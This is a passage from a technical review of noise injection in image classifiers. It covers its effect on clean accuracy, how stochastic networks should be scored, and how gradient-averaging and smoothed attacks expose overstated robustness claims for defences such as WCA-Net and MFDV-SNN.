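The noise lowers the error with 10 examples, makes no difference with 36 and raises it with 100. The best noise level is σ = s/(β√n), so four times as much data halves the best level, and perfectly reliable labels reduce it to zero. In one dimension, only label errors can distort the fit, but with thousands of inputs, very different functions can also fit the same few pictures. Which one a network learns depends partly on which pictures are in the training set. Shrinkage can reduce this chance error too, even if every label is right.

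Noise that raises squared error does not always lower accuracy. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever wx is above zero makes the same predictions with w = 0.8β as with w = β, so the noise would not change its accuracy. Accuracy can fall when noise shrinks some inputs' weights much more than others. In a linear model with independent inputs, noise multiplies the weight of an input with variance v by v/(v + σ²). At σ = 0.5, an input with variance 1 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps about 4%. If two classes differ mainly in low-variance inputs, strong noise leaves little weight on the inputs that distinguish them.

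### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari's *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) makes the best-documented recent claim that noise raises clean accuracy. They train on clean pictures for P epochs, add noise to every picture for L epochs, and repeat. Their main setting is P = 5 and L = 1, which makes 20 of 100 epochs noisy. They tried Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 1. Impulse noise moves pixel values towards mid-grey on average, so the gradient term in the expansion above does not vanish. Their formula for impulse noise drops terms of order σ², where σ is now the share of pixels replaced. That share goes up to 0.65, so the formula is only a rough guide at the strongest settings.

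Switching from clean to noisy images can suddenly change the size of the weight updates. Wiemann's team therefore records the average gradient length in the last clean epoch and rescales each noisy gradient to a fraction f of that length, so f = 0.4 gives 40% of the clean average.

On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet trained from scratch with gradient scaling had a clean error (100 minus clean accuracy) of 25.7% without noise, 24.9% with Gaussian noise and 24.8% with impulse noise, averaged over five seeds. Without the scaling, the error was 27.6% with Gaussian noise and 26.0% with impulse noise. Removing gradient scaling, a detail that many papers on noise would not mention, thus changed the effect of Gaussian noise from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.9.

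How often the noisy epochs come matters even more. The last column below gives the average error on corrupted pictures for the networks trained with Gaussian noise:

| Clean epochs between noisy ones (P) | Clean error, Gaussian (%) | Clean error, impulse (%) | Corruption error, Gaussian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all epochs noisy) | 43.4 | 42.0 | 50.7 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 25.3 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
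| 5 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 25.4 | 47.5 |
| 20 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 50.6 |
| No noise | 25.7 | 25.7 | 52.6 |

Someone who cares mainly about corrupted pictures would choose P = 1 and accept a 2.6-point loss in clean accuracy. The first row is hard to interpret because, with no clean epochs, there is no clean gradient length to scale by, and the missing scaling may cause part of the damage.

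The gain of 0.8 points is uncertain. Both averages have a standard error of 0.3, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, and the gain is about 1.9 times that. With five runs on each side, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, nearly 10% of the time. The impulse gain of 0.9 is 1.8 times its combined standard error. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same averages of 25.7 and 24.9 with standard errors of only 0.1, which would make the Gaussian gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Wiemann and colleagues don't explain why the standard errors differ.

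The way they chose their settings also favours the noise. They picked P for its results on clean data, and f = 0.4 was roughly the best value in their trials. They had a validation set for at least one experiment, but they don't say whether they used it for these choices, and the plots for f show test accuracy. The reported Gaussian result matches the run at P = 10 on clean error and both corruption measures, but matches the run at the stated P = 5 on none of them. Comparing the best of several noisy settings with a single standard network will tend to show a gain even if the noise has no effect.

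Another weakness is the baseline's low accuracy. Its clean error of 25.7% means an accuracy of 74.3%, 6.5 points below the figure Bunzel gives for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Wiemann's networks may have been smaller, and they seem to have trained on less data. The paper reports 156 updates per epoch with 256 images each, or about 40,000 training images instead of the usual 50,000. Noise might help less in a better-trained network, which would have fewer errors to correct.

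Wiemann's team added each kind of noise to plain training and to four other methods, including AugMix and Cutout, which blanks out a square of each picture. On CIFAR-100, clean error fell in nine of these ten comparisons and stayed the same in the other, and this consistency is evidence for the method. However, Cutout without noise had the same clean error as the interleaved Gaussian noise, 24.9%, so the noise did no better than an older and simpler augmentation.

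On ImageNet, they fine-tuned pretrained networks and got these clean errors:

| Network | No noise (%) | Gaussian (%) | Impulse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |

The clearest gain is 0.7 points for ResNet-50 with impulse noise, about three combined standard errors. The transformer, ViT-B/16, gained more from Gaussian noise. Including comparisons where noise was combined with other methods, clean accuracy rose in 16 of 20 and fell in four, and three of those four were the transformer with impulse noise. These comparisons share baselines, so they are not 20 independent tests. The ResNet-50 baseline is weak here too. Its accuracy of 74.2% is 2.3 points below the standard ResNet-50 on RobustBench, and the network with impulse noise is still 1.6 points below. The noise may partly be recovering clean accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

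Wiemann and colleagues suggest that the gains arise because noise acts as a regulariser and helps the optimiser escape from poor solutions. Regularisation should narrow the clean gap, usually while worsening the fit to the training data, whereas better optimisation should improve that fit. Clean training accuracy would help to tell these effects apart, but the paper reports only test results, so readers cannot use the identity given earlier to split the gain into fit and gap.

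It is also unclear whether the alternation itself matters or only the total amount of noise. Before any gradient scaling, noise in one epoch out of five adds about a fifth of the average penalty of constant noise. Constant noise at σ/√5, or about 0.45σ, would add the same average penalty. Wiemann's team compared seven schedules, including constant and steadily decreasing noise, but did not test constant noise at this lower level.

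### Noise on inputs, activations and weights

Ferianc and colleagues ran a broader comparison and gave every type of noise the same tuning effort. They first tuned the learning rate and weight penalty of a standard network, then kept both fixed and ran 50 trials for each type of noise. The trials varied the strength of the noise and how often a batch received it, with σ between 0.0001 and 0.1. Ferianc's team chose settings by the loss on held-out training pictures and then trained three networks from different seeds. These are the clean test errors, in percent:

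| Training noise | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.33 | 12.04 | 44.69 | 54.15 |
| Gaussian, inputs | 16.45 | 12.02 | 44.34 | 53.28 |
| Gaussian, activations | 16.33 | 11.44 | 44.58 | 53.96 |
| Gaussian, weights | 16.60 | 10.53 | 42.97 | 54.20 |
| Dropout | 13.83 | 8.93 | 41.51 | 43.26 |
| Random cropping and mirroring | 14.67 | 5.39 | 26.51 | 39.73 |

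Input noise hardly changed the error on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.35 points on CIFAR-100, which is well within the spread between runs. Weight noise lowered the error by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100 but did not lower it on the other two datasets. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, did much better than any of the Gaussian noises. On all four datasets, gradient noise did worse than no noise, and it raised the CIFAR-10 error to 16.41%.

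The standard networks in this comparison trained without cropping or mirroring, which is why their errors are so high. Those two augmentations cut the CIFAR-10 error by more than half. Both are standard on CIFAR, so noise is useful in practice only if it still helps alongside them. Ferianc's team did not test Gaussian noise this way, but they did test dropout. Dropout alone lowered the CIFAR-10 error by 3.1 points, but it raised the error from 4.78% to 5.07% when added to a network that already used AugMix, cropping and mirroring, with each method's own best settings. It also raised the error slightly on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and by 0.9 points on SVHN. When they tuned all the settings together, dropout helped only on TinyImageNet. A gain from noise over an unaugmented network is therefore weak evidence that the noise will help in normal training.

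Noise sometimes improved a network's accuracy but made its confidence less reliable. Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network with weight noise made fewer mistakes than the standard network but had a higher calibration error, 6.5% compared with 4.0%.

Outside image classification, Gaussian noise did best on regression with small tables of data, where noise on the weights, activations or inputs was among the most useful kinds. That agrees with the shrinking-slope example. Ferianc's team also trained small text classifiers on newsgroup posts and film reviews, with fixed-size word vectors as input. About half of the noise types lowered the error. Dropout was among the best overall, but it made the results worse for one network on the newsgroup posts. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large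 language model with noise on its embeddings, the vectors that represent its input text.

### Noise in part of the training set, and very small training sets

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of noisy images rather than the share of noisy epochs. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding Gaussian noise, impulse noise or blur to between 0% and 100% of them, and repeated each setting ten times. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, clean accuracy stayed roughly level as the share of noisy images grew, but with σ = 0.3 and 0.5 it fell. Clean accuracy stayed near 92% with impulse noise on 5% of the pixels and fell to about 91% with impulse noise on 20%.

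Adding noise to only 10% of the training pictures produced most of the gain on noisy test pictures, with little effect on clean accuracy. Ramírez-Agudelo's team describe the noise as a regulariser, but their evidence is mainly the improvement on test pictures with the same kind of noise, and a network can improve on those because it has trained on similar pictures. A regulariser would normally also narrow the gap between training and test accuracy on clean pictures. The study doesn't allow that comparison because it reports clean training accuracy only for the standard network, where it is above 99%.

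The length of training may also have affected these results. The noise experiments stopped at 100 epochs, but the standard network improved from 92.89% at 100 epochs to 94.22% at 200. This 1.3-point gain is larger than the loss from the strongest impulse noise. If noisy images slow down learning, longer training could remove part of the measured loss.

The shrinking-slope example suggests that noise may raise clean accuracy when data are scarce. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) used only 509 chest X-rays to train a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They trained only the final classifier of a pretrained ResNet-50 and added random noise to each X-ray in every epoch. They repeated this with 31 seeds and tested on X-rays without added noise, 97 from the same medical sources as the training images and 849 from other sources.

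| Test pictures | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) | AUC without noise | AUC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources | 77.3 | 77.2 | 0.886 | 0.858 |
| Other sources | 71.4 | 79.2 | 0.827 | 0.879 |

AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The "generalization gap" in this study is the difference between scores on the two test sets. With noise, the absolute gap in AUC shrinks from 0.060 to 0.021, but its direction reverses, so the network does better on pictures from other sources than on those from its own. Accuracy on pictures from other sources did improve, by 7.8 points. Mai and Hall give no training scores, so the study doesn't show whether the train-test gap shrank.

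Even with so few training examples, noise did not help on pictures from the training sources. It also lowered AUC on such pictures in all three of Mai and Hall's other pairings of sources. In one pairing, accuracy on pictures from the training sources fell from 73.2% to 61.2%. One likely reason is that Mai and Hall trained only the last layers. A small classifier on fixed features is less able to overfit, so a regulariser has less to correct, and the fixed layers cannot adapt to noisy pictures.

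### Choosing σ and recognising underfitting

The gap between the standard network's training and test accuracy on clean data is worth checking before choosing a noise level. If these are 100% and 95%, noise that works by narrowing the gap can raise test accuracy by at most 5 points. If the gap is already close to zero, regularisation can barely raise test accuracy, and any loss of fit will directly lower it.

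The amount of noise a given σ represents depends on its units. After scaling CIFAR pictures to the range 0 to 1, most code also divides them by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25. Noise of σ = 0.1 added after that division equals about 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale. The effective amount of noise also depends on the share of pictures or epochs that receive it and on any gradient scaling, so σ alone isn't enough to repeat an experiment. Wiemann and colleagues' description of their main runs is also incomplete, since it lists P and f but no σ.

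Because the penalty grows with σ², a sensible search uses values spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and includes zero. It also runs each value with several seeds, selects σ by clean validation accuracy, and gives the standard network the same number of tuning trials. Selecting by accuracy on noisy pictures usually leads to a higher σ.

A noise level that worked elsewhere is only a starting point. Ferianc and colleagues found that settings for input Gaussian noise transferred less well between image datasets than settings for cropping or AugMix, and that transferring settings to a new architecture was even harder. The best noise level also depends on the size of the training set. In the shrinking-slope example, the best σ for a tenth of the data is about three times the best σ for all of it, so a σ tuned on a small subset to save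 time would be too large for the full run.

To recognise underfitting, freeze the weights of each network and measure accuracy on the training pictures twice, once clean and once with the training noise. The table compares a noisy network with a standard one:

| Clean training accuracy | Noisy training accuracy | Clean gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower | High | Narrower by more than the fall in training accuracy | The noise is helping |
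| Much lower | Also low | Narrower, but by less than the fall | Underfitting |
| Much lower | Much higher than the clean figure | Any | The network has adapted to noisy pictures |
| The same | High | The same | The noise has little effect on clean data |

An underfitted network may only need more training if its accuracy on clean training data keeps rising as the run continues. If that accuracy has levelled off, a lower σ is worth trying.

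A network that does better on noisy training pictures than on clean ones has seen too few clean pictures, and mixing some in can help a great deal. In the interleaved study, using clean pictures in every second epoch reduced the clean error of networks trained with Gaussian noise from 43.4% to 28.3%, although restored gradient scaling may account for part of that. Batch normalisation can cause a similar mismatch. It rescales activations with averages collected during training, and if all the training pictures were noisy, those averages are slightly wrong for clean ones. Recomputing them on clean training pictures takes one pass through the data and does not change the weights. If clean accuracy recovers, at least some of the loss came from the averages rather than the weights.

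## Noise kept on at inference: what it costs and how to score it

Leaving noise on after training can lower clean accuracy in two ways. Training under noise gives the network different weights from a standard one, and noise at inference adds random errors to its classifications. Turning the noise off for a test removes the random errors but not the change in the weights, so testing with and without noise lets us measure each loss separately.

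In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the two losses separate exactly. With the noise of σ = 0.5 left on, a line with slope w has an average squared error of:

(β − w)² + σ²w²

The first term comes from the wrong slope and the second from the noise added at inference. For the line trained with noise, they are 0.04β² and 0.16β².

Averaging the output over k passes with independent noise divides the second term by k:

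| Passes averaged | Error, trained with noise (w = 0.8β) | Error, trained without noise (w = β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200β² | 0.250β² |
| 2 | 0.120β² | 0.125β² |
| 3 | 0.093β² | 0.083β² |
| 10 | 0.056β² | 0.025β² |
| Noise off | 0.040β² | 0 |

With three or more passes, the line fitted without noise does better. The best slope for k passes is β/(1 + σ²/k), or about 0.98β for ten. A network trained on single draws of noise but used with ten averaged passes has therefore been fitted to more noise than remains after averaging. This reasoning applies less well to deep networks, where strong noise can push activations into ranges that didn't occur in the later layers' training. Averaging many bad outputs doesn't help much then.

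The same split works for clean test accuracy:

cost = (standard − treated with noise off) + (treated with noise off − treated with noise on)

Suppose a standard network scores 95% and a noisy one scores 93% with its noise off, 90% on one noisy pass, and 92.5% when ten noisy passes are averaged. The changed weights lower accuracy by 2 points. The random errors lower it by another 3 points with one pass but only 0.5 with ten. This second drop can also be negative, because some networks have adapted to noisy activations and do worse without the noise. The noise-off score then understates the accuracy these weights can reach.

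### One pass, an average or a vote

Scoring a stochastic network with a single pass takes the least compute, and the expected accuracy is the average over all draws of the noise. Averaging the class scores or probabilities over several passes usually raises accuracy. Another option is a majority vote, which uses the class predicted most often across the passes.

Voting across passes helps on pictures the network usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. In a hypothetical test of 100 pictures in two classes, the network always gets 80 right, gets 15 right on 60% of passes, and gets 5 right on 40% of passes.

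| Votes | Chance of being right, "60%" picture | Chance of being right, "40%" picture | Expected number right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 91.0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 91.5 |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 92.5 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 94.8 |

For three votes, the 64.8% is 0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4, the chance that all three passes are right plus the chance that exactly two are. As the number of votes grows, the score approaches 95, because the majority becomes reliably right on the 15 pictures and reliably wrong on the 5.

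Voting and averaging can give different predictions from the same passes. If the correct one of two classes gets probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 in three passes, it wins the vote two to one but loses on the average, which is 0.40. If it gets 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, it loses the vote but wins on the average, which is 0.62.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, measured how much averaging matters. They tested four networks on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, and two on CIFAR-10. Two of the networks, a Bayesian network and an infinite mixture, draw their weights at random from learned distributions but train on different objectives. The attack averaged the gradient over 100 noise draws but took only one step, so the robust accuracies would be lower under PGD, which takes several.

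| Network | Clean, 1 pass (%) | Clean, 10 passes (%) | Clean, 100 passes (%) | Robust, 1 pass (%) | Robust, 100 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, FashionMNIST | 83.03 | 85.03 | 85.21 | 35.76 | 36.50 |
| Infinite mixture, FashionMNIST | 79.15 | 85.02 | 85.72 | 44.67 | 47.96 |
| Input noise σ ≈ 0.22, FashionMNIST | 86.98 | 88.47 | 88.63 | 36.15 | 35.91 |
| Input noise σ ≈ 0.32, FashionMNIST | 85.76 | 87.92 | 88.27 | 40.63 | 39.67 |
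| Dropout 30%, CIFAR-10 | 92.08 | 92.66 | 92.74 | 42.64 | 42.82 |
| Dropout 60%, CIFAR-10 | 92.68 | 93.60 | 93.69 | 47.18 | 47.02 |

Averaging ten passes gives 86–92% of the gain from averaging a hundred. For the infinite mixture, the hundred-pass gain is 6.6 points, larger than many of the losses debated in papers on noise. Comparing its single-pass accuracy with another method's ten-pass average would therefore be misleading. The study includes no standard networks, so it doesn't show how much any of these noises reduces clean accuracy.

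Däubener and Fischer conclude from a derivation for a simplified case that the number of passes at inference does not affect robust accuracy. This fits five of their six networks reasonably well, but the infinite mixture gained 3.3 points. It also fails for WCA-Net, a network with learned noise from *A Stochastic Neural Network for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Robustness* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020). Averaging its outputs over ten draws left clean accuracy at 93.2% but lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 71.4% to 68.8%. Clean and robust accuracy should therefore be measured with the same number of passes. Otherwise researchers could report the clean accuracy of an averaged network alongside the robust accuracy of a noisier one, even though no single network has both.

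Repeated testing creates a different error. Many evaluations attack each picture several times and count it as lost if any attempt succeeds, but a stochastic network can misclassify the picture on one of those attempts by chance. If it classifies an unaltered picture correctly on 95% of passes, it gets four passes in a row right only 81% of the time, so four attacks that have no effect would appear to work on 19% of such pictures.

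*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes an extreme version of this problem. Its classifier can abstain, and it will eventually do so on almost any clean image that is run through it enough times. The researchers therefore fixed a set of noise draws for each attack in their tests with repeated attacks. Anyone else can check for the problem by running the whole attack procedure with the perturbation budget set to zero, since any drop below ordinary clean accuracy then comes from the scoring.

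### Why attacks must average gradients

Random gradients cause the opposite error, making a network look more robust than it is. PGD follows the loss gradient, which in a stochastic network changes from pass to pass. The attack computes its perturbation under one draw of the noise, and the network then classifies the perturbed image under another.

The usual remedy is to average the gradient over n draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation:

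ω = (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ ℓ(fⱼ(x), y)

Here fⱼ is the network under the j-th draw. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean one tenth as large as its standard deviation. A single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, 100 draws to 84%, and 1,000 draws to 99.9%. An attack with many steps does some of this averaging without extra draws per step, since every step uses new noise.

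When the network averages its probabilities over several passes, the attack should take the gradient of the loss on that average. With cross-entropy, this gradient differs from the average of the gradients from each pass.

Däubener and Fischer explain the effect with geometry. For a network whose scores change linearly with the input, the distance an attack must travel to make the network prefer class c is:

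r = margin / (‖g‖ · cos α)

For the noise drawn at inference, the margin is the correct class's lead over class c, g is the gradient of that lead, and α is the angle between the attack's direction and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. If the margin is 1 and g has length 2, a perfectly aimed attack must move the input a distance of 0.5 to reach the boundary. An attack that is 60 degrees off must move it a distance of 1, so it fails with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, though a perfectly aimed attack would succeed with that budget. At 90 degrees or more, the attack never reaches the boundary.

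Using more noise draws in the attack reduces the angle α. In Däubener and Fischer's tests, every network's accuracy under attack fell as the attack went from 1 draw to 100, and the measured angles shrank as predicted. The angle never reaches zero because the attacker still doesn't know the noise at inference. Some of the protection can therefore be real, but a test with few draws also counts protection that an attacker using more draws would remove. Gradient averaging lowered WCA-Net's accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4% under PGD and from 82.9% to 77.6% under a single-step attack.

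AutoAttack, the standard tool for testing networks without noise, can be a weak test of networks with noise. Its random mode for stochastic networks runs two gradient attacks and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested AutoAttack on networks that randomly alter each picture before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, AutoAttack was much less effective than an ordinary attack with gradient averaging.

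Robust accuracy measured in the random mode is best read as an upper estimate. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% in this mode for a stochastic CIFAR-10 network with 86.81% clean accuracy, and warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure. Robust accuracy also keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, which the paper treats as a sign that the gradients are informative. That may be right, but an accuracy still falling at the largest number of steps also means the attack hasn't converged.

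*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows how far a reported robust accuracy can fall under a stronger attack. The defence applies random transformations to the picture at several resolutions and combines the results from inner layers. Its developers claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, but an attack designed for this defence reduced them to 11% and 14%. There had been good reason to expect better, because attacks with no limit on perturbation size produced pictures that looked like the target class, an effect previously seen in truly robust networks.

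Averaging the gradient over a stochastic network's noise is sometimes not enough, because the loss can be so uneven around a picture that even an accurate gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) therefore average over nearby pictures as well. At each step, their attack adds Gaussian noise to the current picture to make m neighbours, then averages the gradient over all the neighbours and over n draws of the network's own noise at each one. This takes m · n gradient calculations per step, so an attack with 10 neighbours, 20 draws and 100 steps needs 20,000 per picture.

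Weak tests are common because strong ones take so much computation. Using 1,000 test pictures instead of 10,000 is a better way to reduce it than cutting the number of draws, because a smaller test set adds a known sampling error (about 1.6 points for a robust accuracy near 50%) and no bias. The number of draws, steps or neighbours is probably sufficient once doubling it no longer lowers robust accuracy.

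### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not depend on any particular attack. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs the network on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. It then uses the share of copies that gave that answer to calculate an ℓ2 distance within which no change to the image can alter the result.

Imagine a flat boundary between two classes at distance d from the picture. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ leaves the noisy copy on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives:

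d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, for a given p, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a safe distance for any network even though real boundaries are not flat. At p = 0.9, the distance is 0.32 with σ = 0.25 and 0.64 with σ = 0.5.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method uses a lower limit estimated from the votes. If all 100 votes agree, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance at σ = 0.25 is 0.38. The distance rises to 0.62 with 1,000 unanimous votes and to 0.80 with 10,000. A small number of passes therefore limits the guarantee even for a picture the network never gets wrong.

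Raising σ increases the distance for any given p, but it also hides more of the picture, so p falls and the correct label loses the vote on some pictures, which lowers clean accuracy. The network normally trains on noisy pictures too, because otherwise it would do badly on the noisy copies. This training changes its weights, which adds the first kind of loss.

Lécuyer's team published an earlier version in 2019 that averages the network's outputs instead of counting votes. Eustratiadis and colleagues' comparison table for WCA-Net lists this version at 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, and 25.0% under PGD. The clean accuracy is about 8 to 9 points below that of the standard WideResNet-28-10 networks mentioned earlier, though all these networks were trained separately. The PGD figure is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while a smoothing guarantee concerns ℓ2 changes.

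Däubener and Fischer's two networks with input noise use the same version of the method. When σ rises from about 0.22 to 0.32, clean accuracy falls by 1.2 points on one pass but by only 0.4 on the average of 100 passes. Here, most of the extra loss on one pass came from random errors that averaging can remove. However, FashionMNIST is an easy dataset, and noise of this size probably hides more of what matters in a colour photograph.

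A denoiser is a second network that removes the noise from each copy before classification, so the classifier can keep the weights of a standard network. The remaining loss of accuracy comes from details that the noise destroyed or the denoiser got wrong. The matched baseline is the same classifier on clean pictures without the denoiser.

### Networks that learn their own noise

Several teams claim to have made networks robust by learning the noise during training, with no adversarial examples and almost no loss of clean accuracy. If true, this would take far less computation than smoothing or adversarial training. The designs all add a reward for large noise, because it makes the training loss worse and training would otherwise shrink the noise towards zero.

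*Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues) presents a design called SE-SNN. Each noisy layer predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every activation, and training rewards noise up to a chosen level.

WCA-Net adds noise only once, to the 32 values that enter the final layer. The noise is correlated across those values, and training rewards it for lying along the directions the final layer uses to separate the classes. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes MFDV-SNN, which also adds noise just before the final layer. Its noise is independent, and training rewards larger variance without an upper limit.

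The theory behind WCA-Net is easy to misread. For two classes, it limits how much an attack can raise the chance of a wrong answer:

increase ≤ Δ / (√(2π) · s)

Here Δ is the most the attack can change the score without noise, and s is the standard deviation that the noise gives the score. Larger noise lowers the limit, but the limit covers only the difference between clean and attacked error. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and an attack can change the score by 4:

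| Noise in the score (s) | Clean error (%) | Error under attack (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 22.7 | 59.9 | 37.2 |
| 40 | 47.0 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

With very large noise, the attack makes almost no difference because the network is already guessing. A network that keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy must be closer to the first row, with leads that are large compared with the noise. Noise that small cannot by itself stop an attack strong enough to reverse the lead. Any real robustness has to come from training that made the scores harder to change, so a claim of high robustness with no loss of clean accuracy needs to be tested with a particularly strong attack.

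The clean figures themselves are mostly good, measured against each team's own standard networks:

| Network and dataset | Standard (%) | With learned noise (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCA-Net, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 0.1 |
| WCA-Net, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 70.1 | 2.1 |
| WCA-Net, ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.4 | 93.4 | 0 |
| WCA-Net, LeNet++, FashionMNIST | 90.8 | 90.1 | 0.7 |
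| MFDV-SNN, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 93.7 | −0.8 |
| MFDV-SNN, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 69.4 | −0.6 |
| MFDV-SNN, ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.9 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| MFDV-SNN, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 1.2 |
| MFDV-SNN, ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| MFDV-SNN, WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 0.8 |

WCA-Net loses 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, although Eustratiadis and colleagues say it has no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. MFDV-SNN gains accuracy in two comparisons and loses it in four. Some of MFDV-SNN's baselines are also weak. Its standard WideResNet-34-10 scores nearly 9 points lower on CIFAR-100 than the slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10 in Bunzel's comparison. The scoring also differs, since WCA-Net uses one draw of the noise and MFDV-SNN averages 15.

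Yu and colleagues tested SE-SNN against adversarial attacks only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and show the results as curves, so there is no figure to report for the loss in clean accuracy. The 92.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 that later papers quote comes from the WCA-Net comparison, which gives 93.3% for a standard ResNet-18. That suggests SE-SNN loses about 1 point. In separate experiments on shrinking networks, Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network had the same 26.2% error as the original, but that result belongs with training-only noise because they turned the noise off for testing.

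The robustness claims have held up less well than the clean accuracy figures, and WCA-Net's original results already gave reason to doubt them. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 73.2% at a budget of 1/255 and 71.2% at 8/255, so an eightfold increase in the budget lowered accuracy by only 2 points. At 8/255, Square, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, lowered accuracy to 49.0%. PGD also uses the gradients, so it should be at least as effective as Square. Its much weaker result probably means that the gradients were misleading.

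The 2022 attack with neighbouring pictures came from WCA-Net's own developers, and it confirmed the problem. These are robust accuracies for ResNet-18 under 100-step attacks:

| Network | CIFAR-10, PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, smoothed PGD (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD (%) | CIFAR-100, smoothed PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-SNN | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| WCA-Net | 58.6 | 37.6 | 39.0 | 10.8 |

WCA-Net keeps about half the robustness on CIFAR-10 that the first paper claimed. SE-SNN keeps very little, and ordinary PGD showed this when run for enough steps.

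Even the stronger attack may be too weak in places. A WCA-Net built on WideResNet-34-10 still has 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under that attack. If the budget was the usual 8/255, that would beat the 42.66% of the RobustBench leader, a much larger, adversarially trained network evaluated with a far more demanding test. A better attack would probably lower the WCA-Net's figure.

Eustratiadis and colleagues did not test MFDV-SNN, whose claims are the boldest of the three. Yang and colleagues report 79.6% robust accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, and 79.2% when the attack averages gradients over 80 noise draws. They take the small difference as evidence that the gradients are sound. But averaging over noise draws at one image corrects only for the randomness of the gradient. Averaging over neighbouring images as well lowered WCA-Net's robust accuracy by 21 points.

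The paper's own results give another reason to doubt the 79%. At a budget of 32/255, Square reduces MFDV-SNN's accuracy to 18.6%, while 100-step PGD leaves it at 26.4%. If the 79% were the network's true robustness, a ResNet-18 with no adversarial training would also be more robust than the RobustBench leader, which scores 73.71%. Until someone repeats the test with a smoothed attack, the 79% is better treated as a result for one attack than as the network's robustness.

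## Finding out why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's direct matches. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first is that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself, because an attacker can reverse some of the patterns that make a classifier accurate. The second is that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more images than the training set contains. The third is that the network is too small, or that the training objective lowers accuracy unnecessarily.

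The remedies differ, since collecting more pictures would help with a shortage of data but not with a conflict. The explanations also make different predictions:

| Explanation | Clean training accuracy | Clean gap | Cost with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | Falls, unless the network memorises its training pictures | Grows if it memorises them | Levels off above zero |
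| Too little data | Stays high | Grows | Shrinks towards zero |
| Limits of the network or objective | Usually falls | Often changes little | Remains until the network or objective changes |

### Conflict in the data

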